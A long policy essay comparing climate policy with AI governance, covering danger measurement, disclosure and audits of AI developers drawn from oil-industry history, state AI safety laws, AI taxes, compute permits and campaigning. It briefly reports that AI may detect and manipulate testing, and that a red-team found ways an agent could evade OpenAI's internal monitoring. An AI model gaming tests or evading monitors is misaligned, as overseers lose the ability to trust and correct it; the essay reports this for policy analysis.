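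Rival governments can check the same temperature readings and get nearly the same answer about how much the world has warmed. The World Meteorological Organization combined six datasets and estimated that 2024 was 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, give or take 0.13°C, which leaves some doubt about whether the year passed 1.5°C. Governments protecting the ozone layer also had something they could measure, which was tonnes of chemicals.

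AI has no measure of danger comparable to global temperature. Governments can measure compute, but it is only loosely related to danger. Benchmark results track danger more closely, but they depend on who runs the test and how. Anthropic also warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring temperature.

Perhaps the nearest thing to a common scale for AI capability is METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. It helps track progress, but it mostly covers software work, and a model that can finish programming that would take a person a week may or may not be able to help build a weapon.

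Schwab's proposal fails the six-question test as stated, because AI does not meet the condition that made measurable limits work for ozone. Schwab partly concedes this by acknowledging that rapid development has made benchmarks hard to set. Drug regulation is a better model. A drug company must convince a regulator that its product is safe and effective, using evidence suited to that drug, and no law sets a single score that every drug must reach.

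Legislators could define the dangerous ability in words in the law, much as the companies' frameworks do, and let a regulator choose the tests and replace them every few months. They could use compute to decide which developers must take part. Independent testers should run the tests and keep some questions secret so developers cannot train for them.

The regulator should require safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out the ability, as OpenAI did with Astra, instead of waiting for proof. Such a rule would hold up some harmless models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 models in every 100 are dangerous, and the tests flag 9 of them along with 18 of the 90 harmless ones. The regulator would then delay 18 models needlessly to catch 9. This is worth doing if letting a dangerous model through does more than twice as much harm as a needless delay, and letting through a model that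 could help someone start a pandemic does vastly more harm than that.

One of the ten dangerous models would still pass the tests, so an AI regulator could ask each developer to show that its safeguards would hold if the model turned out to be considerably more capable than it appeared in testing. *The false certainties of climate policy* (2026) proposes a similar approach for climate negotiators, who would test their plans against several possible futures because they cannot know which one will come.

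## What oil companies knew: disclosure and outside audit of AI developers

A regulator deciding whether an AI model is safe depends heavily on what its developer has learned about it. Oil companies once held similar knowledge about global warming. Their scientists had good forecasts of it, while the companies told the public that the science was doubtful. Californian lawmakers drew on this history when writing rules for AI in 2025, and their documents make its influence unusually easy to trace.

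### What the industry's scientists found

In a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute (API), the American oil industry's main trade association, the Stanford Research Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and warned of melting ice caps, higher seas and "serious environmental damage on a global scale". The institute considered a 25% increase in carbon dioxide by 2000 realistic. The actual increase from 1968 to 2000 was about 14%.

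Exxon began its own climate research in the late 1970s. It fitted an oil tanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea, and its scientists later turned to climate models. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected all the warming projections they could find in the company's records from 1977 to 2003 and compared them with the warming that followed. Company scientists had modelled many of these themselves and taken the rest from outside researchers.

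Between 63% and 83% of the projections matched later temperatures. The lower figure comes from a simple comparison with the temperature record, and the higher one accounts for actual greenhouse gas emissions. The projected warming averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade.

Supran and colleagues also gave the projections a skill score, which measures how much better a forecast did than assuming no warming. Suppose a scientist projected 0.20°C of warming over a decade and the world warmed by 0.18°C. The projection was off by 0.02°C, and a forecast of no warming would have been off by 0.18°C, so the score is 1 − 0.02/0.18, or about 89%. Exxon's own models scored 67–75% on average. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38–66%.

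### What the companies told the public

In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute (API) published a booklet, *Two Energy Futures*, that called for more fossil fuels and played down the risk to the climate. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it misrepresented the views of prominent scientists, including Carl Sagan. Six months earlier John Laurmann, an engineer at Stanford, had told an API task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

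In October 1997, two months before governments were due to meet in Kyoto, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years before. By then, Exxon's scientists had correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused warming would become detectable. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accuses the company of exaggerating uncertainties and pretending not to know whether anyone could ever measure the warming.

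ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public about climate science, and its scientists did publish many of their results in journals. But journalists did not uncover the company's internal memos until 2015. Supran and colleagues report that other documents show the coal industry, electric utilities and the carmakers GM and Ford also knew about climate change early on.

### How the California Report used this history

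Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics to advise on what should replace it. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy came out in June 2025. It examines three historical cases in detail: internet security, tobacco and energy. In each, Bommasani and colleagues use documents from the time and later scholarship to look for the "critical junctures" when regulation could have changed the outcome.

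This method is sensible because it leaves out periods when no rule would have made a difference. It works well for tobacco. In 1966 the first federal rules required a mild one-line warning on cigarette packets, after companies had lobbied against stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. A better-informed Congress might have chosen differently. The energy case covers the research and the booklet but does not name a law or decision that outside assessment would have changed.

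The energy case also contains a small mistake. It describes ExxonMobil's researchers as modelling warming "with 63%-83% accuracy", but those figures are the share of projections that matched the temperature record, not how close each projection came.

The California Report concludes from the energy industry that a company with a commercial interest in a technology should not be the only one to assess that technology's risks. Governments should draw on the company's expertise but have independent assessors check its claims, an approach the report calls "trust but verify". The report does not suggest that AI companies share the motives of oil or tobacco companies, and notes that many AI companies have asked for transparency and published safety frameworks.

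The caveat is fair but does little to weaken the argument. A company can be sincere about safety and still misjudge its own product, especially when a rival is about to release a better one. Outside checks also help honest developers, because without them customers cannot easily tell an honest developer from a dishonest one.

### How far did the report shape California's law?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The bill first dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, a month after the report appeared, Wiener added transparency rules that drew on its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

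The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, then cited the history of the tobacco industry to justify making developers publish a report on each new model, and the history of the energy industry to justify independent audits. Wiener agreed to require the audits every year from 2030. One of the bill's draft findings repeated a sentence from the earlier report's energy case, on the "information asymmetry" that can develop when companies study their own technologies.

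The audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. In September a second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it first among the provisions removed "to address opposition concerns". Companies would no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and could send confidential summaries to the state instead. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. A milder sentence about public trust replaced the finding taken from the energy case. In July the committee had written that the bill would implement the report's recommendations and incorporate its major provisions, but in September it wrote that the bill would implement "some" of the recommendations.

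Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The final text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions the report twice in its findings. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

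The report therefore influenced SB 53, but it was one of several influences. SB 1047 had included safety protocols and audits before the report existed. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* credits the report, while noting that it endorsed no specific bill. It also describes SB 53 as putting companies' voluntary commitments into law. Lawmakers ignored some of the report's advice too. As the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out, the report cautioned against rules that depend on a company's size, yet SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

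The influence of climate history was much smaller. Lawmakers used it mainly to support audits, which they then removed.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which does require audits.

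| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

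Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's whistleblower protections and disclosures to the state begin in 2027, and its framework and audit rules a year later. The law firm thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will operate in those states anyway. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

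There is little sign that the oil companies' example led Illinois to revive the audits dropped in California, a link that would have supported the climate analogy. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) traces the Illinois law largely to the Californian and New York ones, neither of which requires audits. Illinois lawmakers could have found the idea in SB 1047 or in the auditing of companies' annual accounts.

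### Would these laws catch an oil company?

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a compliance audit. If an oil company in 1980 had published a policy of studying climate change and briefing its directors every year, an auditor checking compliance would have found good scientists and regular briefings, and passed the company. The audit would not have required comparing those briefings with what the company was telling the public.

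The part of SB 53 that best fits the oil companies' conduct is its ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general could have used a rule like that against a booklet that contradicted its publisher's own briefings, but would first have had to learn about the briefings. Large AI developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months, but the public cannot see the summaries. The maximum fine is only 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered by the main duties, so a developer might reasonably fear the publicity more than the fine.

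#### Who can blow the whistle?

Employees may be the people most likely to expose a contradiction between a company's research and its public statements. In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for "a right to warn" the public. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or other violation, and a company may not break any law by releasing a model against its own safety policy.

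SB 53 partly solves this by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, so an employee who reports a breach is reporting a violation of the law. The law's new protections cover only staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, though other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. The September amendments removed contractors. The committee acknowledged that this leaves outside testers and auditors, the people the energy case was supposed to bring in, without the new protections.

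### Outside assessors in late 2026

AI companies have meanwhile voluntarily gone further than the Californian law requires. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR now have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

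In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

There is already some evidence that this kind of access is useful. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways they found that an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. An outsider could hardly have discovered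 this by reading the company's published framework. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs for its most capable models.

Some redactions are legitimate, since nobody should publish instructions for evading a company's security. Delays in disclosure are riskier, because an AI company could release a model and begin replacing it within a few months. A delay that short would not have mattered much to a forecast of what the climate would be in 2020.

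The comparison with bank examiners also makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Examiners have a legal right to be in a bank, whereas an AI company has invited its assessors and could decline to renew their agreements. Even legal powers may not be enough. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its examiners had identified many of its weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve did not make it fix them in time.

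### Would earlier disclosure have changed climate policy?

Anyone who draws lessons from the oil companies' secrecy assumes that it made a difference. Bommasani and colleagues write cautiously that independent assessment could have helped policymakers make more thoughtful decisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection turned this into a claim that audits "could have altered the trajectory of the climate crisis".

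It is doubtful that earlier disclosure by oil companies would have changed climate policy, because governments already had much the same information. President Johnson's science advisers warned about carbon dioxide in 1965. In 1979 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5–4.5°C. Supran and colleagues' most damaging finding about ExxonMobil was that its projections were as good as those of independent scientists. But this also means that governments would have learned little from the projections that they could not have learned elsewhere. When the Senate voted against a treaty like Kyoto in 1997, its stated objections were the cost and the exemption for developing countries.

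A warning from an oil company might still have mattered more than a forecast from environmental scientists, because people expect those scientists to worry about the environment and would have found the company harder to dismiss. In 1995 the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that publicly questioned the science, had an internal draft stating that the basis for human influence on the climate was "well established and cannot be denied". If the group had published that before the Senate vote, American politicians would have had to argue about cost alone. Some would have found it harder to oppose every measure, but the cost argument was strong enough by itself to defeat a treaty in 1997. Disclosure in the 1980s would probably have weakened the later campaign of doubt and brought forward some domestic policies, without changing the main course of emissions.

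The argument for disclosure is stronger for AI than for oil, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model. An AI developer that withheld a dangerous test result might be the only one who knew about the danger.

### What climate adds to tobacco

The California Report concludes from tobacco, much as it does from energy, that governments need independent verification. Tobacco companies confirmed in private research that their products were harmful, while paying to spread doubt in public. Tobacco is the clearer case because lawmakers chose a weak rule at an identifiable moment. Financial audits are a third precedent, with a much longer record than the other two.

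The energy industry does add a case in which the important evidence was a forecast. By the 1950s doctors could count the smokers who had died of lung cancer, but in 1980 there was no such count for climate change, and the oil companies' knowledge consisted mostly of models and projections. AI developers likewise have to estimate harms that have not happened yet. A disclosure law based only on tobacco might require test results and injury reports but omit a company's internal forecast of what its next model will be able to do.

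The case is unusual on the six-question test because it offers no arrangement to copy. It is a failure, and nobody tried the remedy drawn from it on oil companies. Most of its lessons about audits can also be drawn from other precedents. But it gave one committee a reason to ask for something specific, which most climate analogies have not done, and it can still improve the details.

Illinois has a year before its audits begin, and it could ask auditors to compare a developer's internal risk assessments and forecasts with its public statements, in addition to checking that the developer follows its own framework. California could restore protection for contractors so that outside testers can safely report any contradictions they find. Both states could give assessors a legal right to stay and to publish, and have a regulator, rather than the company, decide disputed redactions.

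## Carbon prices, subsidies and campaigns: how climate policy gained and lost support

An audit can reveal that a company is taking a risk, but it doesn't make the risk less profitable. Economists have long wanted climate policy to reduce the profit from polluting by charging polluters for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Most governments found it easier to subsidise clean energy. American politicians face a similar choice over AI, and several have proposed to tax it.

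### How a carbon price works

Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the first can cut its emissions for $20 a tonne and the second for $80. If the government halves the total by making each factory cut 50 tonnes, the cuts cost 50 × $20 + 50 × $80 = $5,000. If it instead charges $50 for each tonne emitted, the first factory stops emitting, because cutting is cheaper than paying, while the second pays the charge and keeps emitting. Emissions still fall by 100 tonnes, but the cuts cost only 100 × $20 = $2,000. The second factory also pays $5,000 in tax, which the government can spend or give back to the public.

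The government did not need to know which factory could cut cheaply. It could also have used cap and trade, issuing permits for 100 tonnes and letting the factories buy and sell them. If each starts with 50 permits, the first sells its permits to the second for between $20 and $80 each. A tax fixes the price of pollution and leaves the amount uncertain, and a cap does the reverse.

Few policies have had as much support from economists as a carbon tax. The *Economists’ Statement on Carbon Dividends*, published in January 2019, called it the most cost-effective way to cut emissions at the necessary scale and speed. Its original signatories included 28 Nobel laureates and four former chairs of the Federal Reserve. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Leading economists offer 5 carbon tax recommendations* explains that a tax encourages low-cost cuts and low-carbon inventions across the whole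 economy.

### How much prices cut emissions

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) pooled 80 studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes. Introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4% on average, compared with what they would otherwise have been. The estimate fell to 6.8% when the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Europe's scheme reduced emissions by about 7% at an average price of $20 a tonne, while China's regional pilots reduced them by 13% at prices of $3 to $8. Price levels did not explain the differences between schemes, perhaps because some places had more cheap ways to cut emissions.

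In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) first searched the records of 41 countries for sudden drops in emissions that economic growth, population and weather could not explain. They then checked a list of about 1,500 policies to see what each government had done around the time of each drop. They found 69 large drops, averaging 19.4%, and 63 of them came within two years of a new or tighter policy.

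About 70% of those 63 drops coincided with two or more policies. Bans on fossil-fuel heating and similar rules for buildings coincided with drops of around 32% when combined with other policies, but only 13% when used alone. Taxes were the exception, doing about as well alone as in combination. Britain set a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, and its electricity emissions fell sharply in 2015 and 2016. Earlier studies mostly credited the price, but Britain had also announced the end of coal power, tightened its air-pollution standards and subsidised renewables.

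More than 63 of the 1,500 policies may have worked, because the method misses small reductions and one drop can follow several policies. The method also cannot show which policy in a mix contributed most. In developing countries, Stechemesser and colleagues found no large drop in electricity emissions that followed a carbon price. The OECD's *What works* (2025) attributes this partly to prices that were too low. Carbon pricing cuts emissions, but at the prices governments have been willing to charge, it has not cut them nearly enough.

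### Why governments preferred subsidies

Drivers see a carbon tax every time they fill up, but the cost of a fuel-efficiency standard is hidden in the price of the car. France dropped a planned rise in fuel tax in December 2018 after weeks of "yellow vest" protests. Australia repealed its carbon tax after two years. In the United States, the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

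Canada tried to win support for its fuel charge by returning about 90% of the money to households. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) found that many Canadians underestimated their rebates, and that telling them the true amount did not increase their support. Prime Minister Mark Carney ended the charge for consumers in April 2025 but kept the carbon price for industry. Canada's experience suggests that an AI "dividend" may not be enough to make an AI tax popular.

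Subsidies are politically easier because a few people gain a lot and everyone else pays a little. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power for 20 years and charged the cost to electricity customers. Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand. The price of panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about 11% of its starting level (0.8¹⁰). German customers paid for some of the early doublings, when solar power was too expensive to sell without subsidies.

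Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in 2015 that clean-energy subsidies also build industries whose companies and workers will defend climate policy, which makes a carbon price easier to pass later. That happened to some extent in Europe. But in 2025 the US Congress sharply cut the wind and solar subsidies it had passed three years earlier, even though much of the new factory investment had gone to districts with Republican representatives. The new industries saved some subsidies, such as those for batteries, but could not save them all from a hostile majority.

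*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* calls climate policy an "ugly mishmash" of standards, subsidies and rebates, and expects AI safety to need a similar patchwork. It adds that polluters often ignore improvements that would save them money, such as insulation, so governments have to back up incentives with mandates. AI companies in a hurry may well neglect cheap safeguards too.

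### Taxes on AI

The most detailed American proposal, a House bill from August 2026, would tax large AI companies on the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever raises more, and spend the money on jobs in fields such as housing and child care (Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the rates and covers several rival plans. Roll Call describes others in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) and *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

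| Who | What they would tax | Main use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Public jobs | House bill |
| Senator Warren | Energy used by data centres | Health care, jobs and education | Proposal |
| Senator Sanders | Half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, once, in shares | A public wealth fund | Senate bill |
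| Senator Kelly | Technology companies | Workers who lose their jobs | Senate proposal |
| Virginia | Electricity used by data centres | State budget | Law since June 2026 |

Virginia's tax is the only one of these in force. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) calls it the first statewide tax in the country tied to data centres' electricity. It came out of a months-long budget dispute, according to *Spanberger distances herself from data center ban proposals* (Rowe, 2026). *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that the legislature capped the tax and kept the industry's existing tax breaks. Virginia therefore now both taxes and subsidises data centres, much as many governments tax petrol while subsidising oil production.

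The federal government subsidises the industry too. Ramzanali (2026) reports in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A legislator who wants AI companies to bear more of their costs could start by removing a tax break, which requires no new definition of AI.

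Defining what to tax is an obstacle. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks what counts as one robot and how anyone would identify one token. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so a tax per token would reward those that used fewer, longer ones. The House bill largely avoids this problem by taxing the value of tokens rather than their number. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) suggests that cloud providers, which run the models, count the tokens sold and report the tax to the government.

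#### Would a tax make AI safer?

These taxes would do little to restrain dangerous AI. If the price of using AI halved every year (an invented figure), the falling price would cancel out a 2% tax in about ten days. A company that expects to dominate a huge market will not give up a new model over a tax of that size.

The deeper problem is that the harm from a thousand tokens depends on what they contain, which may be a soup recipe or a working cyberattack, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. A tax on electricity has the same weakness. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres and estimates that a typical query uses about 0.3 watt-hours. At those rates, the tax on a million queries would be about $16, whatever the queries were for.

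*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share the costs and gains more fairly, and to pay for oversight. The third is the most convincing for safety. Regulators struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and a 0.1% tax on $100 billion of annual industry revenue would raise $100 million a year, roughly what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. Legislators don't need climate policy as a model for this, since American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their own products since 1992.

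Opponents say an AI tax in one country will drive the industry elsewhere. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that he would rather have decisions about AI made in America than in China. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, warn that two of the Senate plans could push data centres overseas. Climate policymakers call this problem carbon leakage, and many responded by giving factories free emissions permits. A token tax could avoid much of this problem by taxing sales to domestic customers, wherever the data centre is.

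### Tradable permits for compute

Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a cap is safer than a tax when harm rises steeply beyond some point, because a tax leaves the quantity uncertain. For this reason, some of the people most worried about advanced AI have proposed a cap.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, a scenario of what its writers think governments should do. In it, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Participating countries limit the growth of their robots and computing power to a factor of four per year, and auction tradable permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a tax on capital that pays for a universal income, and notes that the permits would be hard to evade because a company has to buy them before it builds anything.

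*Plan A by AI 2040*, a critique, quotes a permit price of about $200,000 per robot in 2032. At that price, permits for ten million robots would raise $2 trillion. The critic thinks the price would be even higher, and that this would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system for AI computation to reduce the industry's emissions and help universities and small companies, which could profit by selling permits they don't need. In carbon trading, governments often hand out free permits according to a benchmark, such as the emissions of the most efficient steelmakers per tonne of steel. A company that beats the benchmark has permits left over to sell. Bornstein and Bedi would reward efficient AI companies similarly.

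Greater efficiency lowers a steelmaker's emissions per tonne of steel, but it lets an AI developer get a more capable model from each permit. Bornstein and Bedi themselves cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched leading models at a fraction of the cost after American export controls limited its supply of chips. A compute cap would encourage the same ingenuity everywhere, so governments would have to keep tightening it to hold capabilities steady. No government has adopted either permit scheme, and Plan A needs an agreement between the two governments least likely to trust each other.

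### Can safe AI become the cheaper kind?

Solar power beat coal because it delivers the same electricity for less money. Safe AI may never have that advantage, but some safety research has already improved AI products. Partly to make AI follow human intentions, researchers developed training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method later made ChatGPT useful to millions of people.

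Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions and does not delete their files. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that someone else might start, or for a two-week pause in training. Training from human feedback also rewards answers that people like, which may not be the honest or safe ones. So the market will probably supply the kinds of safety that users notice, and governments will have to require or pay for the rest.

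Public funding for AI safety research is small so far. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Britain launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with several partners in July 2025. This is far less than Germany's electricity customers paid for solar power, but research may need less, because a published method for detecting deception costs almost nothing to copy, while every solar panel has to be manufactured.

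Cheap safety methods can also make laws possible. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* gives the example of watermarking AI-generated content, which governments could require once a reliable method exists. Governments similarly required clean technologies once those technologies were good enough for the public to accept.

### Do facts, fear or disasters win support?

*Notes from the other existential risk* says climate campaigners spent years on better graphs and the message that 97% of scientists agree, and then relied too heavily on fear. Research broadly supports the criticism of relying on facts to persuade people. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) tested about 1,500 American adults on science and numeracy. The best scorers were no more worried about climate change, and they were the most divided along cultural lines. Knowledge seems to have helped people defend the view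 they already held.

The evidence on fear is more mixed. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short messages and exercises on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A frightening message increased sharing of climate information the most, by 12 percentage points, but it reduced the effort people put into a task that paid for planting trees. Writing a letter to a child of the future increased support for climate policies the most, but by under 3 points. The personal approach that the essay recommends therefore also has only a small effect, at least when people try it once.

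AI campaigners who talk mainly about rogue systems also overlook what worries most people. In an Anthropic survey that the essay cites, 64% of people named job loss as a concern and 27%, the lowest share, named rogue AI. The essay suggests starting from everyday concerns. This worked in climate policy partly because a coal plant causes both asthma and global warming, so parents who wanted cleaner air and people who feared rising seas could campaign to close the same plant. But a tax that protects accountants' jobs does nothing about biological weapons, so campaigners who use jobs to win support should make sure the same bill includes safety measures.

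#### Disasters

The same essay argues that disasters such as Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 produced far less change than people expected. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) found that support for environmental measures on Californian ballots rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within five kilometres of a recent wildfire, but almost entirely in Democratic areas. The fires mainly strengthened support among people who already cared about the environment.

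Disasters have led to reform in other fields when someone had already prepared the reform. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill before Congress when Americans learned in 1962 that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Congress passed a stronger version within months. This fits Roman Krznaric's idea, quoted in the essay, that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old system. According to the essay, AI policy has plenty of ideas but lacks the movement. An AI safety group can prepare by drafting its bill and finding sponsors before the next serious incident.

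### Party politics and Schwab's advice on allies

Schwab's advice to campaign through existing political channels is sensible, but in the United States the channels that climate groups opened now run mostly through one party. In 1997 roughly half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with only about two-fifths of Republicans. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) found that Republican voters became more sceptical after Democratic politicians featured in news on climate change, so a message can lose supporters because of who delivers it.

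AI has not yet divided Americans in this way. *Is AI safety the new climate change?* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The poll found almost no difference between the parties. Politicians do not divide neatly by party either. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call in June that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad", while Rounds opposed it.

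Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and the electricity bills that voters blame on data centres. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it finds that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. It thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though President Trump would have to sign it.

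The new majority may be tempted to legislate without the other party. Faivre and Cen consider it an advantage that the Senate can pass taxes with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. Democrats used that procedure to pass the 2022 climate subsidies without any Republican votes, and Republicans used it to cut the subsidies in 2025. An AI law that passes more slowly but with votes from both parties may last longer.

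American AI campaigners should therefore follow Schwab's advice about existing channels but choose several different ones. Unions, churches, parents' groups and national-security conservatives all have access to politicians and reasons to worry about AI. Even cross-party support has to be maintained. Nearly every British MP who voted on the Climate Change Act in 2008 supported it, but in 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal it.

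### Displaced workers and data-centre towns

Daniel Raimi, who wrote the article in *Resources* on energy policy's lessons for AI, has long studied what happens to workers when a coal mine or oil field closes. He fears that AI could put tens of millions of people out of work faster than earlier economic changes did, and that the backlash would bring candidates with anti-AI platforms to power. He suggests wage insurance, broader public health coverage and training for growing industries, or even a universal basic income.

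Spain offers some evidence that such help changes votes. In 2018 its Socialist government agreed with unions to close most coal mines and spend €250 million on early retirement, retraining and the local economy. Diane Bolet and colleagues (2023) found that the Socialists gained votes in the mining towns at the next election, compared with similar places elsewhere. The unions had helped write the deal, which probably made the promises easier to believe.

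When a coal mine closes, a government can easily identify the miners who lose their jobs. AI may instead remove a few jobs from every office, and nobody will be able to prove which layoffs it caused. Wage insurance would suit these workers better than a programme that requires proof of why they were laid off. In an American scheme for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, the government paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for two years, up to a total of $10,000. Benjamin Hyman and colleagues found that the scheme got people back to work sooner and raised their earnings over the following years. A government could offer the same to anyone who loses a job, whatever the cause.

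Raimi advises giving data-centre towns a share of the benefits. A more modest policy is to keep the towns from paying the costs. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio rule that requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects other customers if a company asks for a new power line and then changes its plans. Any state can copy the rule without having to define AI.

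### Preparing for harms that get through

Climate campaigners long regarded adaptation as giving up. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", though *Notes from the other existential risk* says he had changed his mind by 2008. By then adaptation had missed out on years of funding and attention, often in the places that needed it most.

Preparing for cyclones has saved many lives in Bangladesh. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there. The country then built thousands of shelters and a warning system that relies on local volunteers, and a comparably strong cyclone in 2007 killed around 4,000.

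Researchers at GovAI, whom the essay quotes, urge something similar for AI. They argue that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. A government can also reduce the damage from harmful uses. For example, it could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or pay hospitals to practise working without their computers.

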